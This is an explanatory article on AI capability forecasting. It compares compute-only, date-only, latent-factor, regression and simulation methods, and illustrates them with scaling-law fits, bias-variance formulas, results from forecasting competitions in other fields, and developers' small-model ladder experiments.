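# Do few-variable models forecast AI capabilities better than rich multi-factor models?

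## What is being forecast, and what counts as a variable

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI models will be able to do before they are built. Governments and AI developers want these estimates so they can prepare for new capabilities. Some methods use a single quantity, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the calendar date. Others use dozens of quantities in a regression or a simulation. Researchers disagree about how much the extra quantities help. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because "few variables" has at least three meanings and published "forecasts" are not all about the same kind of thing.

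A typical task is to predict a future model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Early in 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems in Python, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted that in January 2026 a model with simple tools and no special help would solve 54% of the problems, and a model inside the best available scaffold (the prompts, tools and retry rules that people build around a model) would solve 87%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, as the research group Epoch AI reported in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the higher forecast was about six points too high.

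The forecasts of 54 and 87 differ mostly because they assume different setups, not because the future is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that already existed, solved around 33% of the problems in Pimpale and colleagues' plain scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A forecast of "the score" therefore has to specify the setup.

### Compute, loss and the logistic curve

Many forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb that people still use, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. The factor is 6 because running one token forward through the network takes roughly two operations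 per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about four. By this rule, training Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The most direct effect of more compute is lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or performance to scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 when developers divide the compute well between model size and data, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. Other versions use L(C) = L∞ + k/C^α, where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The slope can differ from one experimental setting to another, so *From Approximation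 to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

Nobody can read off from a loss figure whether a model can fix a bug. That is a question about downstream capability, what a model can do on actual tasks, and a benchmark score has a constraint that loss lacks: it cannot go below 0 or above 1. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-shaped function, the logistic curve:

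score = σ(a · log10 C + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The number a sets how steeply the score climbs with each tenfold increase in compute, and b sets where the climb happens. Suppose a = 2 and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50%, which makes b = −48. The curve then gives 2% at 10^22, 12% at 10^23, 88% at 10^25 and 98% at 10^26. Each successive tenfold increase therefore adds about 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. A forecaster whose data stop at 10^23 has seen no score above 12% and must infer where the steep part begins from small differences among low scores.

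### The families of method

Compute-only methods fit that curve, or one like it, to existing models and read off the score at a larger C.

Date-only methods predict from a model's release date instead of its compute. The best-known example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), predicts a time horizon instead of a score. The researchers, most of whom work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and then estimated the length of task that each AI model completes half the time. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that length against release date and found that the length doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Growth has since sped up to tenfold a year, a doubling about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update.

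Latent-factor methods start from a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few underlying numbers can summarize most of the table. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) extracts those numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first, PC-1, serves as a measure of general capability. An observational scaling law predicts performance from such factors, rather than from compute as an ordinary scaling law does.

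Regressions with many inputs add facts about how developers made a model. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 92 open models and records their size and token count, along with features such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the share of code in the training text. Its regression would be an ordinary scaling law if it used only size and token count and assumed a power law.

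Simulation models use equations to represent what drives AI progress (researchers, chips, the automation of research) and are run forward in time. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a simpler model with 8. Expert judgement requires no formula. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people gave forecasts for 2025. Their median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, close to the 87% from the fitted curves.

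### Three meanings of "few variables"

A method can have few inputs, meaning quantities the forecaster feeds in. It can have few fitted parameters, meaning numbers the forecaster estimates from data, such as a and b above. (These are separate from the billions of parameters inside an AI model.) Or it can have few latent dimensions, meaning it describes each model's abilities with only one or two underlying numbers. A method with few of one often has many of another.

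The logistic curve in compute has one input and two fitted parameters. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random gets 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If a forecaster estimates that floor and ceiling from the data, the curve has four fitted parameters but still only one input.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench scores in two steps. They use a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then a logistic curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The forecast has one input, release date, and four fitted parameters, in addition to the ratings themselves.

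Capability indices are where the counts come apart most. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place all models and all benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The formula gives each model one capability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. Epoch AI maintains a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated 253 parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less two that fix the zero point and unit of the scale) from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. They also penalised large parameter values (regularisation), so the fit has somewhat less freedom than it would with 253 unconstrained parameters. To forecast, they fit a line to the best models' capabilities over time, which adds one input (the date)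 and two parameters.

| Method | Inputs to the forecast | Latent dimensions | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve in compute, one benchmark | Compute | None | 2 |
| Time horizon by release date | Date | 1 | 2, plus 2 for each AI model |
| Release date to Elo to benchmark | Date | 1 | 4, plus an Elo rating for each AI model |
| One-number capability index, extended by date | Date | 1 | 2, plus 253 in the index |
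| Observational scaling law with three factors | Scores on 8 other benchmarks | 3 | 5, plus the weights that turn scores into factors |

The parameters behind an index matter because the index's values are used in the next step as if they were data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar one-number index to track AI prices, reports that the measurement error varies widely across its capability estimates. A trend line that weights every point equally doesn't account for this variation.

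The number of inputs to a forecast can understate how many variables it depends on. A release date has no causal effect, but Pimpale and colleagues suspect that it works as a predictor because it sums up two things that have both grown over time, better algorithms and more training compute. Forecasting from the date alone therefore means assuming that the many variables behind it will keep moving together as they did before. The word "parameter" also has a different meaning in simulation models. The eight parameters in METR's model are ranges that rest on "basically educated guesses", and nobody fitted them to a record of past forecasts.

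### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The logistic curve predicts a score from compute, so forecasting the score at the end of 2027 requires a compute figure for the models of 2027. A conditional forecast takes such a fact about the future model as given. An unconditional forecast has to predict that fact as well, and any error in it affects the predicted score. In the worked example, a forecaster who expects 10^24 FLOP predicts 50%, but if the developer uses three times as much compute, the score is 72%. The same threefold error at 10^25 FLOP changes the score by only seven points, because the curve is flatter there. The compute figure may also never be available. By early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues could no longer find it for most frontier models (the most capable of their time), so they used dates instead.

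To place a new model among the others, a latent-factor law needs the model's scores on other benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists. Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed, would do on tests of multi-step agent work. They used its scores on ordinary benchmarks and a curve fitted only to weaker models. This method could help an engineer decide whether an expensive evaluation is worth running, but someone in 2021 forecasting the capabilities of 2023 models would first have had to guess GPT-4's scores on all the ordinary benchmarks.

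### Measuring the misses

The usual measure of forecast error is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 2, 4 and 12 percentage points give an RMSE of √((4 + 16 + 144) / 3), or about 7.4 points (0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1). The plain average is lower, at 6 points, because squaring gives the 12-point miss more weight in the RMSE.

The choice of AI models used to measure a forecast's error matters at least as much. In-sample error measures how far the curve is from the AI models used to fit it. Adding parameters to a least-squares fit never raises this error, even if they capture only noise. Out-of-sample error measures how far the curve is from AI models not used in the fit. Adding parameters can raise this error, which statisticians explain as a trade-off between bias and variance.

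Some out-of-sample tests are much harder than others. To check whether their index predicts time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to a random 60% of the models and tested it on the other 40%. A random split leaves late models in the fitting set, so the test is partly interpolation. The samples can also be tiny. In the same exercise, scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath alone gave an R² (roughly, the share of the variation that a fit explains) of 0.97, against 0.85 for the whole index. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations come easily with so few. Ruan and colleagues split by scale instead. In their default test, they fitted 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted 30 larger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against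 20 newer models, which leaves less room for self-deception.

A backtest fits a forecasting method to earlier data and tests it on later data. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. When they tested PC-1 as a predictor, they recomputed it each time from the scores available up to that point and left out the benchmark they were predicting, so that the answer would not leak into the input. Some leakage remains in any backtest, because a researcher who in 2025 chooses a curve for the data of 2023 already knows how 2024 went. Simulations of automated research have very little past data to test on, and METR considers a backtest of its model probably infeasible because so little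 automation took place before 2025.

This makes published error figures hard to compare. When Pimpale and colleagues gave their curve the later models' actual PC-1, a conditional forecast, the RMSE on benchmark scores was 0.068. When they first had to predict PC-1, the RMSE was 0.082 using release date and 0.105 using compute. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.068 covers all the later models, while the other two cover only the few models that beat everything before them. Papers also report error differently. Ruan and colleagues use mean squared error, where 0.01 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.10, and Liu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 3 to 28% over a regression on size and tokens alone. Even a lower RMSE in one paper than in another does not show that its method forecasts better unless both methods had the same information about the same models.

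## Statistical theory: when an added variable lowers or raises forecast error

A variable can have a real effect on AI capabilities and still make a forecast worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the size of that effect from past AI models. When there are few past models, the error in that estimate can make the forecast less accurate than leaving the variable out would. Statisticians call the error from poor estimates variance and the error from leaving something out bias.

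Write a future model's score as y = f + ε, where f is the score that the true relationship implies and ε is noise with variance σ². Now imagine rerunning history many times with different noise in the past scores. The forecaster would fit slightly different coefficients each time and so make a different forecast, ŷ. The expected squared miss has three parts:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = σ² + (E[ŷ] − f)² + E[(ŷ − E[ŷ])²]

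The first part of the error is noise, which no method can remove. The second is squared bias, the squared distance between the average forecast and the truth. The third is variance, the scatter of the forecasts around their own average. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) splits the avoidable part of a regression's error in the same way. Adding a relevant variable usually lowers the squared bias and raises the variance, so the expected error falls only if the squared bias drops by more than the variance rises.

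### What each coefficient costs

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared misses on past data. In an idealised case its expected squared error on a new observation has an exact formula. With n past models and p inputs, it is

σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves a version of this and credits the calculation to Breiman and Freedman's *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (1983). Suppose a forecaster has data on 12 frontier models, the noise is 5 percentage points, and the inputs beyond the first two have no effect.

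| Inputs | Excess squared error on new models | Typical miss on the 12 past models | Typical miss on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 4.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 6 | 120% | 3.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 9 | 450% | 2.5 points | 11.7 points |

The third column uses a formula from Abu-Mostafa's Caltech lecture slides, in which the expected squared error on the fitted data is σ²(1 − p/n). On that data, the regression with nine inputs looks almost twice as accurate as the one with two, but it forecasts new models about half as well. With 11 inputs, the expected error on new models is infinite.

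Much of the 450% comes from predicting at new input values. If the new models had the same inputs as the old ones and differed only in their noise, the excess for nine inputs would be p/n, or 75%. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that least-squares error is never lower at freshly drawn inputs than at the original ones.

The formula assumes a linear relationship, normally distributed inputs and noise, noise that is independent and equally large for every model, and future models from the same population as past ones. Frontier models only partly meet these assumptions. Models from one developer share data and methods, so 12 of them probably provide less information than 12 independent observations. The assumption of a normal distribution also matters, and *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) notes that earlier general bounds on expected error with random inputs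 all relied on it. The formula also leaves out the intercept, which adds some error. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how fast the problem grows.

Under the same formula, going from p inputs to p + 1 lowers expected error only if the new input truly explains more than 1/(n − p − 1) of the variance that the current inputs leave unexplained. With 12 models, that threshold is 10% when one input is already in use and a third when eight are. But a second input made of pure noise will appear to explain about 9% of the leftover variance in those 12 models, because least squares fits chance patterns in the data. A forecaster can hardly tell this from the 10% that a useful input needs.

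Searching through candidate variables makes the illusion stronger. Freedman (1983) simulated regressions in which no input had any relationship to the outcome. With many inputs, the R² was still high, and after he dropped the weakest inputs and refitted, the overall regression was highly significant. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, writes that when many variables are available, a regression on a few of them will usually be more accurate than one on all of them.

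Once p exceeds n, many sets of coefficients fit the past data perfectly. If the forecaster picks the set with the smallest coefficients, error can fall again as p grows. Belkin and colleagues show this "double descent" with 40 observations and up to 100 inputs added in random order. When they add the inputs in order of importance instead, error is lowest at some p no larger than n. A forecaster who starts with compute and release date is much closer to adding inputs in order of importance.

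### Forecasting past the edge of the data

The formula averages over new models that resemble the old ones, but a forecast for next year is about models outside the range of the data. Here the variance grows with distance. For a straight line fitted against release date, the excess squared error at date x is

σ²(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average date of the past models. Take 12 models released two months apart, again with 5 points of noise, and suppose the true trend is a straight line. For a model released alongside the twelfth, the typical miss is 5.7 points. It is 7.1 points a year later and 9.0 points two years later.

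Suppose the forecaster adds a squared term so that the trend can bend. This adds one fitted parameter but no new input. The typical error rises only from 5.7 to 6.2 points at the edge of the data, but it reaches 18 points one year out and 41 points two years out. A test on models from the same period as the data would have shown almost no increase in error.

These figures cover only estimation error. If the real trend bends after the last data point, the straight-line forecast will also be biased, and the size of that bias can't be estimated from past scores.

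### Compute and date rise together

The effects of training compute and release date are also hard to separate, because frontier developers have used more compute nearly every year. Statisticians call such inputs collinear. Suppose compute grows tenfold every two years and scores rise 10 points a year. An equation that adds 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute and nothing for the date fits past scores as well as one that adds 10 points for each year and nothing for compute. Any weighted average of the two equations fits equally well.

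In real data the correlation isn't perfect, but a strong correlation still makes the estimates imprecise. A correlation of r between two inputs multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.95, the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large as with uncorrelated inputs.

This alone doesn't ruin the forecast. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) includes a proof that correlations among the inputs don't change the excess error of least squares, provided that no input is an exact combination of the others and that new cases come from the same distribution. The errors in the two coefficients offset each other as long as compute and date keep rising together. But if compute stands still for two years, the first equation predicts no gain and the second predicts 20 points.

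So adding compute to a forecast that already uses the date improves it little while the old pattern holds, and when the pattern breaks, data from 12 frontier models can't determine the right weights. More frontier models of the same kind would help only slowly. Models off the trend are more useful. For example, when a developer releases three sizes of model on one day, compute varies while the date stays fixed. Using such models requires the forecaster to assume that compute has the same effect on small models as on the largest.

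### When leaving a variable out costs more

In the full formula of Belkin and colleagues, an omitted variable adds to the noise. Its effects average out because it keeps varying as it did in the past. The error is much larger when the variable shifts permanently. Suppose a new training technique adds 15 points to every future model's score. A forecast that omits the technique will be 15 points too low on average, and its typical miss will be about 16 points once noise is included. That is worse than the 11.7 points of the overfitted regression with nine inputs, and collecting more old data won't reduce it.

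This is the best argument for rich models, but a regression can estimate the effect of a technique only if some past AI models used it and others didn't. Data from before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 could not be used to estimate their effect, however many variables it included. Anyone who wanted to allow for that effect beforehand needed another source, such as small experiments or expert judgement.

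Where past data do contain the variation, there are cheaper ways to use many variables than ordinary least squares. Regularisation, also called shrinkage, penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λΣβⱼ²

where the βⱼ are the coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The coefficients move towards zero, which adds some bias but can remove much more variance. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the unemployment rate a month ahead from a large set of economic and financial indicators. They found shrinkage essential, while letting the relationships be nonlinear added little accuracy.

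Their review of earlier work also covers collinearity, or strong correlation among inputs. With such inputs, ridge regression behaves much like a forecast from a few latent factors, so a method with a hundred inputs may in effect have only a few dimensions. Lasso, a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, predicted about as well in that work, but its choice of variables was unstable, so the variables it selects are poor evidence about what drives the outcome.

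The other remedy is pooling, in which the forecaster estimates shared coefficients from all the benchmarks or products instead of fitting a separate equation to each. This raises n without a matching rise in p. Pooling works to the extent that the series share those coefficients.

### The record in other fields

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared regressions, which fit a weight to each input, with sums that put every input on a common scale and weighted them equally. Dawes measured the correlation between predictions and outcomes, scoring the regressions on cases not used to fit them. Regression predicted better for 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each (0.46 versus 0.34). Equal weights predicted slightly better for the grades of 90 graduate students with 10 predictors (0.60 versus 0.57), and better for faculty ratings of 111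 students with only three predictors (0.48 versus 0.38).

Dawes said regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor. By that rule, 12 frontier models are too few to estimate separate weights for two inputs, and the 38 models in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues are just about enough. Equal weighting still relies on experts, who chose the variables and knew whether each one was positively or negatively related to the outcome. Dawes argued that people are far better at this than at combining the variables into a prediction. Correlation measures only whether the predictions have the right order and relative spacing, so forecasting an actual score still requires fitting a slope and an intercept to the equally weighted sum.

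*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), the largest review in favour of simplicity, is less relevant here than it appears because its definition of simplicity explicitly excludes the number of variables. It counts a method as simple if its users can understand it. In 84% of 97 comparisons from 32 papers, simple methods did as well as complex ones or better. In the 25 papers with quantitative results, complex methods had 27% more error on average, though Green and Armstrong call their effect estimates crude.

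Two of the cases they describe vary the number of variables, and one favors fewer while the other favors more. In forecasts of television audiences for 12 sporting events, a regression with one input, fitted to 34 observations, had 37% less error than two regressions with more inputs. The formula above would predict a gap of only a few percent between one input and three, so estimation error alone doesn't explain the result, and with only 12 events, chance could have had a large effect. In forecasts of US presidential elections, an equal-weights model with all 27 variables from nine published regressions had 29% less error than the best of the nine. That model had many inputs but no separately fitted weights, so the variance formula's penalty for added variables doesn't apply to it.

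Results from large forecasting competitions have been more favorable to complex methods. The M4 competition compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that the winner, a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods, was close to 10% more accurate than a benchmark that combined simple forecasts. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat that benchmark.

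A pure machine-learning method won the next competition, M5, in which teams forecast four weeks of daily Walmart sales for 42,840 series. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner averaged six models for each product in each store, used prices, promotions and holidays as inputs, and had 22.4% less error than the best simple benchmark. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, and more than half did worse than a naive forecast.

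M5 also allows a direct test of added variables. Information on promotions and special events improved exponential smoothing, a standard method, by about 6% overall. The gain was 25.5% for total sales but disappeared for single products in single stores, where noise hides the effect. Conditions favoured extra inputs. The initial data covered 1,913 days, so holidays and promotions had recurred many times, and essentially all of the top 50 teams pooled data across series. AI forecasters have no comparable record of repeated events.

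A large sample doesn't guarantee that added variables will lower forecast error either. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families from more than 15,000 features recorded between birth and age nine. Using data on 2,121 families, they trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. The median gain in R² over a regression on a single feature was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes, the single-feature regression did better, even though it was among the candidates, because the selection procedure had picked another candidate that looked better by chance.

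For height, a simple regression on sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and the elaborate winning procedure gave 0.62. When Cantrell and colleagues added one more feature by hand, height percentile at age nine, the simple regression also reached 0.62, so the thousands of further variables added almost nothing. They caution that flexible models might gain more from larger datasets, such as national registries.

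For a forecaster with a dozen frontier models and a horizon of a year or more, this evidence favours one or two inputs and a trend with tightly limited curvature. To reduce forecast error, a third input must explain more than a ninth of the remaining variance and must have varied separately from the date. With the 92 open models that Liu and colleagues catalogued, the threshold is nearer 1%, so training details may well help, at least for models like those 92. Rich forecasting models also do better when outside knowledge fixes most of their weights, or when a variable is about to depart from its past trend and earlier AI models show its effect.

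## Training experiments: predicting loss and benchmark scores from compute

There are few past frontier models to study, but AI developers can train small models themselves and choose how much compute each one uses. A developer first fixes a recipe, which covers the architecture, the mix of training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the rules for setting the learning rate at each size. It then uses that recipe to train a series of small models of increasing size, which engineers call a ladder, and measures their loss on text that none of them has seen. Finally, it fits a curve to those losses and uses it to forecast the loss of a model trained with hundreds or thousands of times as much compute.

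This design separates the effect of compute from that of date, because the developer can train every model in the ladder in the same month. The models differ only in scale, so the forecast needs no coefficients for other factors. However, it holds only for that training recipe. An outsider trying to forecast what the best model of 2028 will do has neither that model's recipe nor a set of smaller models trained with it.

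### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan and colleagues built an early ladder in 2020, with models from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They fitted loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Here Nc and Dc are fitted constants, αN is about 0.08, and αD is about 0.10. With unlimited text, the formula reduces to a power law in model size.

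Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a simpler form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little text. They estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a developer splits its compute between N and D to minimise the loss, both become powers of C, and the formula simplifies to E + k/C^0.15, where compute is the only input.

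The two papers disagreed about how to split compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. DeepMind tested Hoffmann's rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its predecessor Gopher used roughly the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60.0%. A curve with compute as its only input would have predicted nearly the same score for both.

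Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments. Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer out of their compute count, used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and did not tune the optimiser separately for each model size. These mistakes distort results for small models more than for large ones, so they change the slope of the fitted line, and the error grows as the line is extrapolated further.

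Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the 2022 fit by recovering about 240 data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitting the same formula again. The published constants did not fit the points well and contradicted two other estimates in the DeepMind paper. Their confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind's researchers had probably made fewer than 500. These problems arose because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values.

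| | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss left above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | about 90 | about 18 |

Both sets of constants predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, which lies close to the data. But they imply different amounts by which further scaling can reduce loss, and their recommended ratios of training tokens to parameters differ by a factor of five. (Chinchilla itself used 20 tokens per parameter, following the paper's other estimates.) Quite different combinations of floor and slope can give similar predictions inside the range of the data and diverge outside it. Overfitting wasn't the problem, since only five parameters were fitted to hundreds of models.

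### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of small models trained by the same method as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any results from that run, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of its code, and the prediction was very close.

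They also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The equation goes straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem:

−mean of log(pass rate) = a/C^k

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report graphs the third-easiest group, where the forecast was accurate. It describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

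This was a rare example of a real forecast over a long range, but it covered the problems best suited to the method. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, so the logarithm is undefined and can't be extrapolated. OpenAI published no comparable forecasts for the bar exam or the other professional tests that drew attention to GPT-4.

### Two routes from compute to a benchmark score

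Most later attempts predicted loss first, then used it to predict benchmark scores. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes ladder models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP and a flagship trained with 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times as much. Meta's researchers fitted a line from compute to the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, then an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. For the second curve, they could also use the older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with far more compute than the ladder models and so provided data at lower losses. On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast for the flagship was only slightly too low.

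Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the same two-step method on more tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their ladder had 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first step used the five-parameter formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the second used a four-parameter S-curve. The forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a model's score fluctuated between successive checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

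Going through loss has an obvious attraction, because loss is smooth and improves even while accuracy is stuck at chance. But the errors of the two steps add up. If g is the curve from loss to accuracy, then

miss in accuracy ≈ g′(L) × (miss in loss) + (error in g itself)

If accuracy on a four-option test is 0.25 + 0.75σ(10(1 − L)), where L is the loss, a model with a loss of 1.0 scores 62.5%. The curve is steepest there, so an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by almost 4 percentage points. At a loss of 0.6, the same error changes it by about 0.3 points. The error in g, the function that maps loss to score, is harder to bound. Unless older and larger models are available, the forecaster fits g to the results of small models and then applies it at a loss that none of them reached. Predicting loss from compute and predicting the score from loss are then both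 extrapolations.

The second step also assumes that two models with equal loss have equal accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, a model is right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one. The loss on the correct answer doesn't directly measure the probabilities of the wrong ones.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (December 2025) dropped the intermediate step in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy:

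−log(accuracy) = a/C^k

The equation has two fitted parameters, compared with nine in the method of Bhagia and colleagues. If a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 50% and k is 0.15, the equation predicts scores of 61%, 71% and 78% after the next three tenfold increases in compute. It closely resembles OpenAI's equation for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm of an average, whereas OpenAI's averages the logarithms of separate pass rates.

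Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting benchmark scores directly from compute extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then scores from loss, which they attribute to compounding errors in the two-step method. The result fits the theory of bias and variance, since the direct method estimates fewer parameters from the same small set of models. Those models had up to 17 billion parameters and were trained on up to 350 billion tokens, so they used at most about a thousandth of the compute of Meta's flagship model. The result also depends on holding the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. The researchers offer a longer formula for when the ratio varies, but with it the direct method saves fewer fitted parameters. A developer with many older, larger models might still prefer to predict loss first, as Meta did, because those models can establish how scores depend on loss where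 small models can't.

### How many tasks follow a curve at all

A paper that proposes a scaling law naturally shows tasks on which the law works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed all 46 tasks from an earlier, more optimistic study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, the scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped (emergence).

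They also found that small changes in experimental setup could alter the trend. Two teams might compare the same two training corpora on the same task and reach opposite conclusions about which is better because they measured loss on different held-out texts. A curve fitted in one laboratory may therefore not hold in another.

The 39% does not give the odds that a given forecast will work, because the models in that collection had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and small models are near chance on many tasks that larger ones handle easily. The earlier *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) also made a narrower claim than its title suggests. It predicted the average error over a group of tasks, using models with a twentieth of the compute, and averaging cancels much of the noise in single tasks. Krajewski and colleagues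 explicitly reject the view that downstream forecasts are unreliable, but they tested popular benchmarks on which scores rise steadily. They disagree with the paper that reported the 39% more about which tasks a forecaster may leave out than about the curves.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a different kind of negative result. Developers often use small models to choose between training recipes, which requires only ranking them. The researchers trained models on 25 text corpora, in sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they tested whether small models could predict which corpus would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

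The simplest method is to train one small model on each corpus and assume that the corpora will rank the same way for larger models. With models of 150 million parameters, this picked the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight versions of a fitted scaling law tested, each of which extrapolated from models of several sizes, made better decisions for the same compute.

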